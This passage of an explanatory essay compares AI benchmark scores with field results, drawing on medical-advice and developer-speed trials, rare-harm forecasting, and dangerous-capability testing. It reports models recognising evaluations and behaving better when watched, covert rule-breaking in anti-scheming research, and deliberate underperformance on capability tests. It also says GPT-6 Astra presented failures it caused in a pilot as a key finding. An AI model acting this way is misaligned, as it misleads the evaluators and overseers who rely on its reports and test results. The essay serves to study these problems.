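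To account for inconsistency among reviewers, METR also had them judge human-written code that the projects had already accepted. However, the models came from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to the reviewers' comments, which human contributors normally do. The result is good evidence that the benchmark overstated how much of the code was ready to use, but weaker evidence about what a model could achieve after a round of feedback.

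Human graders with a list of criteria can also miss what matters. As Hong and colleagues point out, a model that meets 65% of the criteria has not necessarily done 65% of the work, because it may have met the easier ones. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch and set the limit on other models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader who checked only for a clear finding supported by data could have given it full marks.

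Some benchmarks have flaws of their own. Among Epoch's latest reviews in October 2026, Mantell and Stewart list one benchmark that passed and three that Epoch graded as flawed. Another four could not be graded because too little information about them had been published.

### When people can't use a good answer

The clearest parallel with staff reliance comes from a study of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations written by doctors. Each person had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

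| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People given a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important details when they described the symptoms. The models also mixed correct and incorrect suggestions, and people often failed to pick out the correct ones. Replacing the participants with simulated patients is a cheaper way to test a conversation, but the simulations did not predict these failures.

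The food assistance caseworkers did gain from accurate suggestions, although they rejected many of them. One likely reason for the difference is that they saw a finished suggestion beside each question, while Bean's participants had to work out what to ask. Those participants were not ill, and someone in pain might describe the symptoms more fully or less clearly. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. A test with real people could show whether they do, but a medical exam could not.

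### Faster than what?

Hong and colleagues note that designers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over earlier models. Such benchmarks don't measure how well people would do. Others do include a human baseline. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. But comparing a model with people doesn't show whether people work better with the model than without it.

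In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools made 16 experienced software developers faster. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks, on projects the developers knew well, to be done with or without the tools. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. Colorado's unemployment insurance staff likewise praised a tool that brought no measurable gain.

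METR had recently found that AI systems could complete software tasks that take people one to two hours. METR (2025), describing how it communicates such results, worried that readers would take the slowdown as proof that AI tools are not generally useful. Both findings can be true, because a model may complete a self-contained task by itself and still slow down a developer who knows the project well and must check every line.

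The slowdown was also uncertain. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, put the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. The effects varied so much that the data were compatible with large speedups as well as large slowdowns.

A later trial gave different results.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
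| Later trial, some of the same people | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates rules out a slowdown, but both probably understate the benefit of AI. In a survey by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. This biases the result in the opposite direction from the selection at OpenAI, where researchers had reason to hold back tasks that AI would fail. METR is changing its study design because the problem will grow as developers come to depend on the tools.

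### Harms too rare to appear in a test

A low base rate caused many wrong flags in Amsterdam. In tests of frontier models, harmful events may be so rare that a tester never sees one. Suppose a tester sends a model 10,000 ordinary requests and gets no dangerous reply. The true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, the model would give 300 dangerous replies a day if the public sent it a million similar requests daily.

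Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to extrapolate from a small test. They estimate the probability, however small, that each request will produce an unwanted behaviour. Most requests carry almost no risk, but a larger set is likely to include a riskier one. They therefore measure how the highest probability rises with the number of requests and extend that trend to the much larger number expected in use. Their forecasts worked for sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the test.

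The method relies on test requests that resemble real ones. If some members of the public deliberately search for dangerous requests, a forecast based on ordinary requests will be too low. A fraud model trained on cases that someone had already picked out also suffers from an unrepresentative sample, but here the sample contains too few dangerous requests.

Low base rates also make it hard to monitor a model in use. Suppose 10 requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It will flag nine dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so less than 1% of the flagged requests will be dangerous. A developer will refuse many legitimate users if it blocks every flagged request, or need many human reviewers if it has people check them.

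### Many uses and short lives

A developer can't calculate one figure for a frontier model's field performance, because no single outcome covers all its uses. The same model may help one person fix a program and another choose a medicine. Most conversations also end without anyone recording whether the advice worked, whereas a child welfare agency has records of what happened to the children it investigated.

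Even within AI research, Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things, so neither company's percentage can be used to check the other's. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI counted the delegated tasks that agents completed alone.

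Models also change too quickly for long studies. Allegheny's developers could follow children for two years because the county planned to use the tool for longer. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. By the end of a year-long trial of any of these models, many users would already have replaced it.

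Field results still apply to frontier models if they concern people more than models. For example, patients who leave out symptoms won't automatically stop doing so when they use a new model. Experiments that deliberately vary a tool's accuracy, as the food assistance experiment did, also stay useful for longer than trials of a single model.

### Models that recognise a test

A risk-score formula gives identical stored and live cases the same score. But a frontier model can notice signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually convenient chance to misbehave, and may then act differently.

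Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, used 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, to test whether models can tell the two apart. They asked models to estimate how likely each one was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Much stronger models have been released since.

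Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. Part of the fall may therefore come from recognising the test, and that part would not carry over to real use.

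Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 1% of tests. Running ten times as many tests will measure that 1% more precisely, but the rate in real tasks will still be 5%.

Testers can make their scenarios harder to recognise as tests by basing them on real events. OpenAI designed a new behaviour test for GPT-6 Astra around an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But later models may recognise a copy of a well-known incident, particularly if they learn about it in training. Developers can also study agents doing real work inside the company, which is closer to a pilot. People in a casework trial may also change their behaviour, as the Colorado unemployment insurance staff perhaps did, but they have no reason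 to hide a flaw in the software.

### Why tests for dangerous abilities aim high

An agency testing a benefits tool wants to know how it will perform on an ordinary working day, but someone testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack wants to know the most that a skilled, determined attacker could get from it. To find out, testers give the model good tools and many attempts, and may use a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. METR, for example, tunes the software around a model on one set of tasks and then measures the model on different tasks, so that the result doesn't merely reflect tuning to the test.

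The number of attempts alone can greatly change the chance of success. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, a casual user who tries once has a 5% chance, while the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The 92% figure is more relevant if an attacker can tolerate 49 failures and can tell which attempt worked.

Field results can be lower than such tests suggest without proving the tests wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with language models or with only the internet on laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. These were about four and five people, too few for the trial to have detected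 even a fairly large difference. Across individual tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is evidence that a high score on biology questions is a poor predictor of what a beginner will achieve in a laboratory. But the average beginner's result can't give a developer an upper bound on how much models help, because an expert with the same models might gain more, and today's models are much more capable than those of mid-2025.

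The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences from those in casework. If a test overstates a model's danger, the developer may delay a useful product or block harmless requests. If it understates the danger, people could die. Suppose releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one. The developer should then withhold any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, because at 1% the expected harms of releasing and withholding are equal (0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1). Most models withheld near that threshold would be safe, and that rate of false alarms would be indefensible in a system for stopping families' benefits.

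False alarms also harm different people in the two settings. In Michigan, the accused claimants paid penalties, which the agency collected. When a test wrongly flags a frontier model, the developer loses revenue and its customers wait longer for the release. An agency that profits from flags has a reason to believe too many of them, while a developer that profits from releases has a reason to conclude that its tests are too strict. Outside scrutiny is valuable in both cases, but reviewers should expect errors in opposite directions.

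A test meant to find the upper limit of a model's abilities can still underestimate them. Testers may lack the skill or time to get the best from the model, the model may recognise the test and hold back, or the test may be too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI described that score as the limit of what the test could measure. A perfect score shows that a model can do at least what the test requires, but not how much more it can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure as models improve.

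A county can follow 100 flagged cases and repair its process if it finds too many mistakes. Developers can't correct their tests for the worst harms this way, because they can't release a model to learn whether it will help someone start an epidemic. They can learn from smaller incidents and from trials with volunteers, but they must decide about the worst harms with weaker evidence than a well-run agency could collect about its own tool.

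### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks remain the fastest way to compare models under the same conditions. A tester can run dozens of models on one set of questions before any of them affects a user, and repeat the test whenever a developer releases a new version. A randomised trial takes months and usually covers one or a few models.

Benchmark rankings of models also broadly match practical results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks: 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two models also led Epoch's test of real work, but that test covered only six models, too few to establish how closely the rankings match. The combined score can also hide differences that matter to a particular user. On software engineering benchmarks alone,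 Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164.

Larger experiments support the same conclusion. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks with one of 13 language models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%, though the gains were smaller on tasks that required the model to use tools. Merali compared models by their age and the computing power used to train them, not by benchmark scores, but newer and larger models generally score higher on benchmarks. The food assistance experiment set the chatbots' accuracy directly, and caseworkers with more accurate chatbots gave more correct answers.

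Practical results have also improved as benchmark scores have risen. METR's estimates of AI's effect on developers' speed moved from a slowdown towards a speedup. AI failed every task when an Epoch researcher first tried to automate his own job in February 2026, but by October Epoch had partly automated one of its regular tasks. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment and that the gains may not extend to research with less clear goals.

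All this supports using benchmarks to rank models more than using them to forecast results. A higher score can be good evidence that one model is better than another without showing how much more useful it will be. A ten-point gain may change nothing if a person must still check and repair all the work, but a two-point gain may be enough for an employer to stop checking one kind of task.

METR's best-known benchmark illustrates the difference. It tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, and that length has grown quickly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The chart of this growth is strong evidence that models are getting better at software tasks. Many people who share it suggest that AI may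 soon replace a large part of the world's office workers, but a forecast about jobs also needs evidence from other kinds of work, including how often someone must step in and what happens when nobody does.
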